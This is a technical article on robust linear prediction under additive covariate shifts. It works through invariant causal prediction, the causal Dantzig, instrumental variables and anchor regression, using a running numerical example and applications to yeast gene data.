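# Invariant risk minimisation and distributionally robust gradients under additive covariate shift

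## The prediction problem: environments that differ by added shifts

Invariant risk minimisation and distributional robustness via invariant gradients are statistical methods for prediction under distribution shift, where the data a model is applied to differ systematically from its training data. Both methods learn from several environments and aim to find a prediction rule that still works in an environment absent from the training data. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, an experiment or a time period, with its own distribution of covariates X (the inputs) and response Y (the quantity to predict).

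Ordinary regression offers no such assurance, because its guarantees assume that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) describes an example from the statistician Brad Efron. Training on the first part of a dataset and testing on the last observations gave a very different error rate from the average over many random splits of the same data, apparently because the last observations came from a rather different distribution.

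Such differences are large in intensive care. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. One task is to predict the logarithm of a patient's blood lactate four hours ahead from vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. The databases differ because hospitals use different devices and software, admit different patients, vary in how readily they prescribe some drugs, and measure some things only rarely. A model trained mostly on adult units in the United States and Europe may have to predict for a children's hospital in China.

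Predictors are linear, of the form βᵀX, and the error of β in environment e is the expected squared error E[(Y_e − βᵀX_e)²]. The training environments have weights w_e that sum to one, for instance their shares of the data. The problem is to choose β when the test environment's distribution is unknown but restricted in some way, and the right choice depends on that restriction.

### The model and where it comes from

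Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, write the standard assumption as two equations:

X_e = A_e + η

Y_e = β*ᵀX_e + ξ

The vector A_e is the shift of environment e, and it can be fixed or random. Only its distribution varies between environments; the causal coefficient β* and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ stay the same. The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of A_e. We write Σ_η for the covariance matrix of η, σ_ξ² for the variance of ξ, and Σ_ηξ for the vector of covariances between η and ξ. Environment 0 is the reference, with A_0 = 0.

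These equations follow from a linear structural causal model, a system with one equation per variable that gives the variable as a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. Let H stand for unobserved variables and Z_e for an outside push on the covariates:

X = B_XX X + B_XY Y + B_XH H + Z_e + ε_X

Y = B_YX X + B_YH H + ε_Y

H = ε_H

The second line already has the right form, with β* the transpose of B_YX and ξ = B_YH H + ε_Y. For the covariates, stack the three equations, move all variables to the left and invert. The inverse C = (I − B)⁻¹ exists whenever the system has no feedback loops, and its first row of blocks gives

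X = C_XX Z_e + (C_XX ε_X + C_XY ε_Y + C_XH ε_H).

The first term is A_e and the bracketed expression is η. Shifting one covariate also shifts the covariates downstream of it, so A_e is the total displacement, both direct and indirect.

The derivation also shows why η and ξ are usually dependent. Under hidden confounding, both contain ε_H, the noise of the unobserved variables. If Y causes one of the covariates, both also contain ε_Y, which has the same consequences for prediction.

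Londschien and colleagues give a medical example. Vasopressors raise blood pressure in every hospital. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association depends on how freely a hospital prescribes them. In the notation above, severity of illness is part of H and prescribing policy is part of Z_e.

In this model, shifts act only on the covariates. It therefore excludes hospitals whose patients are sicker (a shift in H) and hospitals where something acts directly on the outcome. Some methods built on this model relax the restriction.

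### A running example, and why this is more than covariate shift

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, study a case small enough to work out by hand, with one covariate and β* = 2. The noises η and ξ are jointly normal with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. For example, we can take independent standard normal variables H, ε_X and ε_Y and set η = (H + ε_X)/√2 and ξ = (H + ε_Y)/√2. The reference environment has no shift. In the second environment, the shift A_1 is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The two environments have equal weights, and the predictor has no intercept.

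In the reference, X equals η, so the expected value of ξ given X = x is 0.5x and the expected response is 2x + 0.5x = 2.5x. In the second environment, X has mean 0.5 and variance 2, while its covariance with ξ is still 0.5. The expected value of ξ given X = x is therefore 0.25(x − 0.5), and the expected response is 2.25x − 0.125. At x = 2, the expected response is 5 in the reference and 4.375 in the second environment. The variance of Y given X also rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

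The distribution of Y given X differs between the two environments, although the mechanism that produces Y is the same in both. In the reference environment, a high X is good evidence of a high H, which also raises Y through a path that does not involve X. In the second environment, part of a high X comes from the shift, so it is weaker evidence of a high H. Similarly, a high drug dose is weaker evidence of severe illness where doctors prescribe freely.

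The term covariate shift normally means something narrower, a change in the distribution of X that leaves the distribution of Y given X intact. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) shows that reweighting observations by any function of the covariates also preserves the distribution of Y given X, whereas structural shifts can move covariates, response and hidden variables together. The usual correction for covariate shift is a reweighting of this kind, and it would fail in the running example. Weighting the reference data so that X has exactly its distribution in the second environment still gives the regression line 2.5x.

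If there is no confounding, so that η and ξ are independent, the expected response is β*ᵀx in every environment, and least squares in any one environment recovers the causal coefficient β*, provided the covariates vary in every direction. With confounding, least squares in the reference environment gives β* + Σ_η⁻¹Σ_ηξ, where the second term is the confounding bias, here 0.5.

That bias can be small. Bühlmann and Ćevid consider one hidden variable that affects all p covariates with roughly equal strength. The length of the bias vector then shrinks like 1/√p, because a spurious effect of fixed total size is spread over many covariates. The problem is most serious when the hidden variable affects only a few covariates.

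### Measuring a shift and bounding it

Expected squared error depends on a shift A only through its second moment, E[AAᵀ]. This matrix is the covariance of A plus the outer product of its mean with itself, so it combines random and systematic displacement. In the running example it is a single number, 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. A fixed displacement of about 1.12 has the same second moment and, in a model without an intercept, produces the same expected error.

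Comparing second moments in several dimensions requires an order on matrices. For symmetric matrices, B ⪯ A means that A − B is positive semidefinite, or equivalently that uᵀBu ≤ uᵀAu for every vector u. Some matrices can't be compared this way. For example, if one shift has size 1 along the first covariate and another has size 1 along the second, neither second-moment matrix bounds the other, because each is larger in the direction of its own shift. For a fixed shift a and a positive definite bound M, the condition aaᵀ ⪯ M is equivalent to aᵀM⁻¹a ≤ 1. The shifts that satisfy it form an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where M allows larger shifts.

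Kostin and colleagues use this order to define the robustness set, which contains every test distribution that the two model equations generate with E[AAᵀ] ⪯ M. The robust risk of β is its largest expected squared error over this set. The user can choose M from knowledge of plausible shifts, but most methods set it to the strength parameter γ times a weighted average of moments of the training shifts. If that average uses full second moments, M in the running example is γ(0 + 1.25)/2 = 0.625γ.

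Given a credible probability model for future environments, one could reasonably minimise the average error over them instead of the worst-case error. The worst-case criterion suits applications where a large error in even one environment would be harmful, or where nobody can say how likely each shift is.

### Deriving the robust predictor

Write u = β − β* for the distance of a candidate from the causal coefficient. The prediction error in a test environment with shift A is

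Y − βᵀX = ξ − uᵀ(A + η).

Square this and take expectations. Since A is independent of the noise and the noise has mean zero, every cross term that contains A vanishes, which leaves

uᵀE[AAᵀ]u + uᵀΣ_ηu − 2uᵀΣ_ηξ + σ_ξ².

The shift enters only through the first term. By the definition of the matrix order that term is at most uᵀMu, and a shift with second moment exactly M reaches the bound. The robust risk is therefore

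uᵀ(M + Σ_η)u − 2uᵀΣ_ηξ + σ_ξ².

This is a quadratic function of u. Its gradient is zero when (M + Σ_η)u = Σ_ηξ, and since Σ_η is invertible there is exactly one solution:

β_rob = β* + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Σ_ηξ.

A single shift distribution is the worst case for every β, so the minimax problem reduces to an ordinary minimisation. The robust predictor is the least-squares predictor for a hypothetical environment whose shift has second moment M.

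Deriving an exact worst-case risk from a matrix bound does not require causal assumptions. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) bound the joint second-moment matrix of X and Y. This gives an exact worst-case risk for any distributions with finite second moments, because the expected squared error of a linear predictor is always a quadratic form defined by that matrix. The causal model restricts which matrices can occur, because it requires a shift a in the covariates to come with a shift β*ᵀa in the response.

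### From least squares to the causal coefficient

With M = 0 the formula gives least squares in the reference. As M grows without limit in every direction, the second term goes to zero and β_rob approaches β*. (If M grows only in some directions, the limit is in general a different vector.) In the running example, the error of the coefficient 2 + d under a test shift with second moment m is

d²(1 + m) − d + 1,

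and the best choice for a given m is d = 1/(2(1 + m)). For m = 0 this is 0.5, so reference least squares gives 2.5. For m = 1.25, the second environment, it gives 2.22. Pooled least squares, which fits both environments together, corresponds to the average second moment 0.625 and gives 2.31. The table follows these coefficients as the test shift grows.

| Coefficient | m = 0 | m = 1.25 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
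|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (reference least squares) | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| 2.31 (pooled least squares) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 1.73 |
| 2.22 (robust predictor for M = 1.25) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| 2 (causal coefficient) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reference least squares is the best choice when nothing shifts, but its error, 0.75 + 0.25m, grows without bound as m increases. The causal coefficient has the same error under every shift, since u = 0 removes every term but σ_ξ². Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Anchor regression* as the minimax solution when the test distributions include arbitrarily strong interventions on the covariates. They also argue that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large, and that when they are not, full invariance reduces accuracy for no benefit.

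The causal coefficient's extra error in the reference environment depends on the confounding. In the running example its error is 1, a third higher than the least-squares coefficient's 0.75. If the noise covariance were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the errors would be 1 and 0.19. The gap arises because a spurious association helps prediction as long as it holds, and the causal coefficient uses none of it.

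A predictor built for an intermediate bound M has a smaller error than the causal coefficient for every m below 2M + 1, even when m exceeds M. For example, the coefficient 2.22 has the smaller error until m reaches 3.5, almost three times the shift it was built for. Beyond that point the causal coefficient is better.

### Balls around the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst-case error over a set of distributions and does not need a causal model. In its standard form, the set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Yang and colleagues object that this limits the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. A set large enough to contain the relevant shifts may also contain distributions that the data-generating mechanism cannot produce, and a smaller set may miss shifts that matter.

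For linear regression the consequence is easy to compute. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. Their version moves covariates and holds each response fixed. For the most common variant of the distance, the worst-case error over a ball of radius δ is

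(√(training error) + δ‖β‖)²,

where ‖·‖ is the norm dual to the one that measures the moves. The reason is that moving a covariate by Δ while Y stays put changes the prediction error by βᵀΔ. The penalty therefore falls on β itself, whereas in the additive-shift model it falls on β − β*. Stefansson and colleagues prove that beyond a certain radius the optimal coefficient is zero. In the reference environment of the running example that radius is 2.5/√7, about 0.94. A coefficient of zero has an error of 12 in the second environment, where 2.22 achieves 0.89.

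The second environment is outside the ball at any radius, because the distribution of Y differs between the two environments and the ball holds it fixed. Allowing Y to move as well does not make the approach work. With ordinary Euclidean distance on the pair (X, Y), a ball around the reference must have a radius of 1.37 to include the second environment. The same calculation applies with the vector (β, −1) in place of β, and the optimal coefficient is 0.85. Its error in the second environment is about 5.1, far worse than the 1.06 of reference least squares, which has no protection against shifts. Most of the ball consists of distributions in which X and Y move independently of each other, and protecting against all of them increases the predictor's error in the second environment.

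But some real shifts are of that kind. Rothenhäusler and colleagues work out the case of measurement error, where the test covariates carry added noise that has no effect on Y. The worst-case error is then the training error plus a ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared size of β. Londschien and colleagues list different measuring devices among the sources of variation for their hospitals. If a new device adds an error with second moment 1.25 to the covariate in the running example, the error of the causal coefficient rises from 1 to 6, and the ridge solution, 1.11, reduces it to 4.2. The analyst has to know whether the covariate itself has moved, which calls for shrinking towards β*, or only its measurement has, which calls for shrinking towards zero.

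Small balls can also guard against a separate problem, sampling error within a single distribution. Stefansson and colleagues bound the error of their estimator for radii that shrink as the sample grows, and one can set such a radius without knowing the noise level. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) takes a middle course by building the structural equations of a causal model into the transport distance, so that the ball contains more realistic distributions. This requires a structural model of the training data.

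The closed-form predictor is not yet an estimator, because β* and Σ_ηξ are unknown and cannot be identified separately from the reference data. A model with β* = 2.5, no confounding and response noise of variance 0.75 produces exactly the same reference distribution as the running example, but in that model 2.5 would be the best coefficient under every shift. The two models give different distributions only when the covariate is shifted, so distinguishing them requires data from at least one shifted environment.

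## Invariant causal prediction and the causal Dantzig (2016 to 2019)

Invariant causal prediction and the causal Dantzig both use shifted environments to recover β*. They rely on an observation, which Shen and colleagues trace to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, that an equation describing how Y arises from its direct causes stays true when someone intervenes on those causes. The equation for Y in the model above is one such equation. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) argued that if the causal equation is invariant, one can learn something about causes by searching the data for invariant equations. They called this method invariant causal prediction, and the journal version of the paper appeared in 2016.

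### Testing every subset of covariates

The method assumes that some set S* of covariates, normally the direct causes of Y, predicts Y with the same coefficients in every environment. The noise ξ must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the covariates in S*, which excludes hidden confounding. In return, interventions may change the covariates in any way, such as by shifting a covariate, holding it constant or altering the equations that link the covariates to one another, but they must not act on Y. The analyst does not need to know which interventions occurred.

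For each subset S of the covariates, the analyst tests whether the conditional distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all environments. The estimated set of causal covariates, Ŝ, is the intersection of all subsets for which the test does not reject invariance.

The guarantee takes one step to prove. Suppose each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. Then S* survives with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it survives, the intersection lies inside it. Hence

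P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The tests need no correction for the number of subsets, because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*. The confidence set for the coefficients is the union of the confidence sets from all surviving subsets, and it contains β* with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Suppose the running example has no confounding, so that η and ξ are independent. Y has variance 5 in the reference environment and 9 in the second, so with enough data the test rejects the empty set. It does not reject {X}, because given X = x the expected response is 2x and the residual variance is 1 in both environments. Suppose we also observe an effect of Y, V = Y + ε, where ε has variance 1 and neither environment shifts V directly. The test does not reject {X, V} either, because V depends on Y in the same way in both environments, but it does reject {V}. The intersection of the accepted sets is therefore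 {X}, which is the correct answer. Least squares on both covariates would halve the error in the training environments, from 1 to 0.5, but its error would be 0.5 + a²/4 in a test environment that shifts V by a constant a.

Peters and colleagues give two tests for linear models with Gaussian noise. The exact test fits a regression to all environments except one and uses an F-statistic to check whether its errors in the remaining environment are as small as expected under invariance. A faster approximation fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between each environment and the rest. In yeast data with single-gene deletions, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in the samples with deletions than in the untreated ones, which rules out the empty set of predictors. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no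 longer significant. For other pairs of genes, the test rejected invariance.

The intersection can omit some direct causes. With a single environment, the empty set is always accepted, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify all direct causes if the experiments include a separate intervention on each covariate, or if the noise of every covariate changes at once. In some graphs, a single intervention is enough if it acts on the direct cause furthest downstream. When Ŝ contains only some of the causes, it is a valid causal statement but a poor basis for prediction, because the distribution of Y given an incomplete set of causes can still change between environments.

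Computation also limits the method, because each additional covariate doubles the number of subsets to test, and 20 covariates give about a million. The search can stop early if the test does not reject the empty set. Otherwise the analyst has to cap the size of S or screen the covariates first, for instance with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

### Why hidden confounding breaks the test

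If the noise covariance is set back to 0.5, the distribution of Y given X again differs between the two environments, so the test rejects {X}, the true causal set, once the sample is large enough. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y rises from 7 to 11. No set passes, and the proof above no longer applies because it assumes that S* passes its test.

A sample too small to reveal the difference is a worse problem, because the method then reports a confidence interval around a confounded slope. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, simulated a system with five hidden variables and examined the method's intervals for a covariate with no causal effect. The intervals should have contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but did so in 92% of cases with 50 observations, 42% with 500 and 30% with 1,000. These figures exclude runs in which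 the method rejected every set, which is the right outcome here and was common in large samples.

Peters and colleagues had proposed a repair that drops the requirement that the residuals be independent of the covariates and requires only that Y − βᵀX have the same distribution in every environment. The true β* meets this condition even under confounding, as long as the environments do not affect the hidden variables, and the coverage guarantee for Ŝ still holds. In the running example, only β = 2 meets the condition, because the residual mean is −0.5(β − 2) in the second environment and zero in the reference environment. But least squares no longer finds the candidate β for a given subset, and Peters and colleagues call the resulting search a formidable computational challenge.

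### Equality of inner products

The causal Dantzig avoids that search by asking for much less than equal distributions. It uses one vector per environment, the expected product of the covariates with the residual. At the causal coefficient the residual is ξ, so

E[X_e(Y_e − β*ᵀX_e)] = E[(A_e + η)ξ] = E[A_eξ] + E[ηξ].

The shift is independent of ξ and ξ has mean zero, so the first term vanishes. The second term is Σ_ηξ, which does not depend on the environment. The product is therefore the same in every environment, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call inner-product invariance. In the running example, the product equals 0.5 in both environments.

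The same vector is the gradient of the expected squared error, up to a factor of −2. Least squares sets this gradient to zero, which does not give β* under confounding. Invariant risk minimisation requires a zero gradient in every environment (solution invariance), whereas the causal Dantzig requires only that the gradients be equal across environments.

Setting the products in environments 0 and 1 equal gives a linear system Gβ = Z, with

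G = E[X_1X_1ᵀ] − E[X_0X_0ᵀ] and Z = E[X_1Y_1] − E[X_0Y_0].

If G is invertible, β* = G⁻¹Z is the only solution. This is the least-squares formula with each second moment replaced by a difference between environments, and the subtraction removes the confounding. In the running example, E[X²] is 1 in the reference and 2.25 in the second environment, while E[XY] is 2.5 and 5.0. So

(5.0 − 2.5) / (2.25 − 1.0) = 2.

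In practice, sample averages replace the expectations, and the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues demonstrate this on a system with three covariates, one that causes Y and two that are effects of Y. The two environments differ only in their noise variances. With 1,000 observations from each, the estimates were 1.00 for the cause and −0.04 and 0.03 for the effects.

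When there are more covariates than observations, the sample version of G has no inverse. The regularised estimator then minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients β, subject to no entry of Z − Gβ exceeding a tolerance λ in absolute value. It is named after the Dantzig selector, a regression method of the same form. If few covariates have a causal effect and the shifts affect those that do, the estimator's error shrinks at the rate √(log p / n), as in sparse regression, where p is the number of covariates and n is the smaller of the two sample sizes.

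### What has to stay fixed

The derivation requires Σ_ηξ to be the same in all environments, a condition that is easily violated. If the variance of the hidden variable H in the running example doubles in the second environment, the noise covariance there rises to 1 and the causal Dantzig returns 4/1.75, or about 2.29. If Y itself increases by 1 in the second environment, the result is 2.4.

The causal Dantzig can also give the wrong answer when an intervention replaces a covariate's mechanism, which invariant causal prediction allows. Suppose the second environment is a randomised experiment that assigns X independently of everything else, with the same second moment of 2.25. Randomisation removes the confounding there, so least squares in that environment alone would give the correct coefficient of 2. But E[XY] is then 4.5, and the causal Dantzig returns (4.5 − 2.5)/1.25 = 1.6. The method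 tolerates hidden confounding only because it assumes that interventions add to the covariates and leave the existing noise in place.

If X is recorded with independent measurement error that has the same variance in both environments, that variance cancels in G and the estimate is still 2, whereas the least squares estimate would shrink towards zero.

Both environments may be shifted, as long as G, which is then the difference between the second moments of their shifts, is invertible. For instance, one environment may shift the first covariate and the other the second. If G is not invertible, Gβ = Z has many solutions. When the reference is unshifted, each solution differs from β* by a vector u that is orthogonal to every shift in the second environment, so the shift does not affect the prediction error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that any solution predicts equally well under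 new shifts of arbitrary size, provided they act only on covariates that the training environments have shifted.

### Comparison with instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that affects X but has no other connection to Y, and an environment label can serve as one. With one covariate and two environments, the instrumental-variable estimate is the difference in the mean of Y between the environments divided by the difference in the mean of X. In the running example this is 1/0.5 = 2, which is also correct.

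The instrumental-variable estimate uses the mean of the shift, while the causal Dantzig uses its second moment. If the shift had mean zero but the same second moment of 1.25, the instrumental-variable estimate would be 0/0, and the causal Dantzig would still give 2. With p covariates, two environments provide only one equation in means, so instrumental variables need mean shifts in p linearly independent directions and hence more environments than covariates. The causal Dantzig gets p equations from two environments, but this helps only if the shifts are random. A fixed shift a has second moment aaᵀ, a matrix of rank one, which gives only one independent equation.

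Instrumental variables require only that the mean of ξ stay fixed. Doubling the variance of H moves the causal Dantzig estimate to 2.29 but leaves the ratio of means at 2.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared the two in simulations with one covariate and a true coefficient of 2. The shift was a fixed displacement of 2 in the first design, and had a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4 in the second. The table gives mean squared errors.

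| Observations per environment | Fixed shift: causal Dantzig | Fixed shift: instrumental variables | Random shift: causal Dantzig | Random shift: instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 24.05 | 36,634 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 4,244 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,863 |

The very large values come from runs in which the denominator, the estimated difference in means, happened to be close to zero. Their reported uncertainties are larger than the values, so they show only that the estimates are unstable. The causal Dantzig is also unreliable at 20 observations.

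The running example is less extreme. With 100 observations per environment, the large-sample standard error is 0.15 for the causal Dantzig and 0.28 for instrumental variables. If the shift were a fixed displacement of 1.12, the standard errors would be 0.15 and 0.13.

*Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) puts instrumental variables and the causal Dantzig in a common form. Let E be a numerical code for the environment, centred to have mean zero. Instrumental variables require E to be uncorrelated with the residual Y − βᵀX, and the causal Dantzig requires E to be uncorrelated with each product of a covariate and the residual. E can also be a continuous quantity, such as a dose, which the original causal Dantzig estimator cannot handle. With more than two environments there are more equations than unknowns,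 and standard theory supplies the most efficient weights for combining them and valid standard errors. The original causal Dantzig paper offered only pooling into two groups or minimising the worst violation. Long and colleagues also define a hybrid that imposes both sets of equations. If the mean of one covariate rises while its variance falls by just enough to keep its second moment fixed, and a second covariate changes only in variance, the hybrid can identify both coefficients but neither method alone can. They report that the new estimators did better than existing ones in many of their simulated settings. On measurements of proteins in single cells, instrumental variables and the hybrid in several cases pointed to more plausible causal relations than the causal Dantzig alone.

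### A test on yeast genes

The causal Dantzig paper's largest application, first published elsewhere, uses the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 untreated samples and 1,479 samples with one deleted gene each. The task was to predict which genes respond to a deletion absent from the training data. The analysts split the deletions into five groups and held out one group at a time. They screened candidate causes with the lasso, then applied the causal Dantzig with the untreated samples as one environment and the remaining deletions as the other. The four predictions the method selected most often all matched strong effects in the held-out data.

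The top predictions of invariant causal prediction also agreed well with the held-out effects, although it ranked the genes differently. Both methods missed some important genes. The agreement among the top predictions is encouraging, because hidden confounding is likely in such data and a deletion is at best roughly an additive shift. But a handful of top-ranked predictions is little evidence of how accurate the coefficients are.

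### The price of unlimited protection

Both methods estimate β*, whose error in the running example is 1 under every shift. For an estimate with the standard error of 0.15 above, however, the average error rises by about 0.024 for each unit of the test shift's second moment m, a tenth of the rate for reference least squares.

But reference least squares does better for small shifts. Its error starts at 0.75 and stays below that of β* until m reaches 1, a shift as large as the ordinary variance of X. Shen and colleagues describe the causal model as conservative and its predictions on moderately shifted data as subpar.

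## Anchor regression and protection against bounded mean shifts (2018 to 2021)

Anchor regression protects less against very large shifts than the causal coefficient does, but it has smaller errors under moderate ones. It adds a penalty to least squares, and the strength parameter γ determines how large a shift the predictor protects against. The method requires an anchor, an observed variable that may influence the covariates, the response and the hidden variables but is not influenced by any of them. The anchor can be a hospital label, a date or an experimental batch, and the analyst needs it only in the training data.

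Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who proposed the method, do not require the anchor to be a valid instrument. If it is not valid, the method no longer recovers β* in general, but its guarantee about prediction error still holds.

### The objective and its special cases

Write r = Y − βᵀX for the residual and Q for the anchor, which may have several components. Let Pr be the best linear prediction of r from Q, and suppose for now that all variables have mean zero. Anchor regression chooses β to minimise

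E[(r − Pr)²] + γE[(Pr)²].

The first term is the error that remains after projecting out the anchor. The second is γ times the part of the error that the anchor predicts.

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary expected squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. With γ = 0, only the first term remains, and the coefficients on X are the same as in a regression of Y on both X and the anchor. If the anchor is an environment label, that regression gives each environment its own intercept.

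As γ → ∞, the objective heavily penalises even a small correlation between anchor and residual, and the solution approaches the instrumental-variable estimate if that estimate is unique. If several values of β make this correlation zero, the limit is the one with the smallest training error.

### Why the penalty equals a worst-case error

Suppose first that the anchor acts only on the covariates and accounts for the whole shift, so that A = LQ for some constant matrix L. With u = β − β* as before, the residual is

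r = ξ − uᵀη − uᵀA.

The noise has mean zero and is independent of the anchor, so the anchor predicts only the last term. Hence Pr = −uᵀA and r − Pr = ξ − uᵀη, and the objective becomes

E[(ξ − uᵀη)²] + γuᵀE[AAᵀ]u.

This is the robust risk from the first section with M = γE[AAᵀ]. The anchor objective therefore equals the largest error over all test shifts whose second moment is at most γ times the second moment of the training shifts. This holds for every β, so the β that minimises the objective also minimises the worst-case error.

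An analyst can minimise the worst-case error without knowing β* or Σ_ηξ, the unknown quantities in the formula for the robust predictor, because the anchor objective contains only X, Y and the anchor.

The proof also works when the anchor acts on Y or on hidden variables. In a linear system, the residual is a linear function of the noise and the external shifts, so the same two terms appear. The robustness set contains shifts in whichever variables the anchor affected in training.

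For such shifts the causal coefficient can be a poor choice. Suppose a test environment of the running example raises the hidden variable H by t. This raises X by t/√2 and Y by three times as much, because Y responds both to X and directly to H. With a coefficient of 3, the prediction rises by as much as Y does, so the error is 1 for every t. The causal coefficient has an error of 1 + t²/2, which is larger than the 0.75 + t²/8 of reference least squares at every t. If the training environments differed by shifts in H, the anchor regression coefficient would approach 3 as γ grows. In a similar example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal coefficient had a larger error than anchor regression with γ = 0, 1 or 5 at every size of shift.

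### Separate environments and the running example

When the anchor is an environment label, Pr is the mean residual in each environment. The objective is then

Σ_e w_e Var(r_e) + γ Σ_e w_e (E[r_e])²,

where r_e is the residual in environment e. The factor γ multiplies only the squared means. If the shifts are random within an environment, their variance enters the first term with a weight of one, whatever γ is. With μ_e for the mean of A_e, the bound on the test shift's second moment is

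M = Σ_e w_e Cov(A_e) + γ Σ_e w_e μ_eμ_eᵀ.

In the running example, the shift has variance 0 in the reference and 1 in the second environment, which averages to 0.5. The squared means are 0 and 0.25, which average to 0.125. With γ = 5, the bound is M = 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125, and the coefficient is

2 + 0.5/(1 + 1.125) = 2 + 0.5/2.125 = 2.235.

The table gives the coefficient for other values of γ, and its error under test shifts with second moment m.

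| γ | Coefficient | Bound M | Error at m = 0 | Error at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.333 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| 1 (pooled least squares) | 2.308 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 2.235 | 1.125 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 2.125 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| ∞ (causal coefficient) | 2 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with γ = 5, the bound of 1.125 is below 1.25, the second moment of the shift in the second environment, because most of that shift is variance. If the shift were a fixed displacement with the same second moment, γ = 5 would give a coefficient of 2.121. If it had mean zero, every γ would give the pooled least-squares coefficient, 2.308, because there would be no difference in means to penalise. Distributional robustness via invariant gradients, covered in a later section, also multiplies the variance part by γ.

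The means in these figures are measured from the reference, where X has mean zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead centre X and Y on their pooled means. The means of X in the two environments are then −0.25 and 0.25, the average squared mean falls to 0.0625, and γ = 5 gives 2.276. The protection is then against shifts away from the pooled mean.

The estimate comes from one least-squares regression on transformed data. The transformation multiplies each environment's mean by √γ and leaves each observation's deviation from that mean unchanged. In the running example with γ = 5, the means of X and Y in the second environment rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1.118 and 2.236, and the reference environment's data stay the same. Averaged over the two environments, X² is then 2.125 and XY is 4.75, so the coefficient is 4.75/2.125 = 2.235. For a continuous anchor, fitted values from a regression on the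 anchor replace the environment means.

The transformed data resemble data from more strongly shifted environments, but the standard errors and p-values that regression software reports for them are not valid. With more covariates than observations, one can run the lasso on the transformed data. For a version of this lasso that weights all environments equally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound the excess worst-case error by a quantity proportional to s(log p + log k)/n_min, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients, p the number of covariates, k the number of environments and n_min the size of the smallest environment. A single very small environment can therefore weaken the guarantee. They still advise equal weights when environments differ greatly in size, because otherwise a small environment has little influence on the penalty.

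### A limit on directions

For fixed shifts, the bound is M = γ Σ_e w_e μ_eμ_eᵀ. With one reference environment and k shifted ones, at most k mean shifts are linearly independent, so M has rank at most k. Raising γ enlarges the robustness set along those directions but does not add new directions.

With two covariates and one shifted environment that moves both up by 1, equal weights and γ = 1,000 give the bound M = 500μμᵀ, where μ = (1, 1). A test environment that moves only the first covariate, even by 0.1, lies outside the robustness set, because for u = (1, −1) the bound gives uᵀMu = 0, while the shift contributes 0.01 to the error. The set contains only test shifts that move both covariates by the same amount. Random variation in the shifts can add directions to M, but increasing γ does not increase protection in those directions.

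Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a case in which one anchor raises a covariate by 1 and a hidden variable by 2. The robustness set then contains only shifts that preserve this ratio. With a second anchor that acts on the covariate alone, the set covers a full ellipse of combinations of the two shifts. But adding anchors does not always help, because protecting against shifts that never occur makes predictions worse under the shifts that do.

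### Choosing γ as a quantile

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give γ an interpretation that needs no causal model. Suppose that X, Y and the anchor are jointly normal with mean zero. Given a value of the anchor, the expected squared error is then a constant variance plus the square of the mean residual. Across values of the anchor, this mean residual is itself normal with mean zero, so its square follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, multiplied by E[(Pr)²]. The α-quantile of the conditional error is therefore

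E[(r − Pr)²] + γE[(Pr)²],

where γ is the α-quantile of that chi-squared distribution.

Setting γ to 3.84 minimises the 95% quantile of the error. Setting it to 5 minimises the 97.5% quantile, and pooled least squares minimises the 68% quantile. The same result holds for separate environments if the mean shifts of X and Y, including those of the new environment, are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero and nothing else changes. The running example doesn't satisfy this condition, because the variance of X also changes.

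"Anchor regression: Heterogeneous data meet causality" recommends choosing γ by cross-validation rather than from a chi-squared table, because the relationship between γ and the quantiles of the prediction error is more complicated when the data are not normal. Each environment is assigned entirely to the training part or the test part. The analyst picks a quantile, say 90%, and chooses the γ that minimises that quantile of the error on the held-out environments. This assumes that future environments will differ from the training ones in roughly the way the training environments differ from each other.

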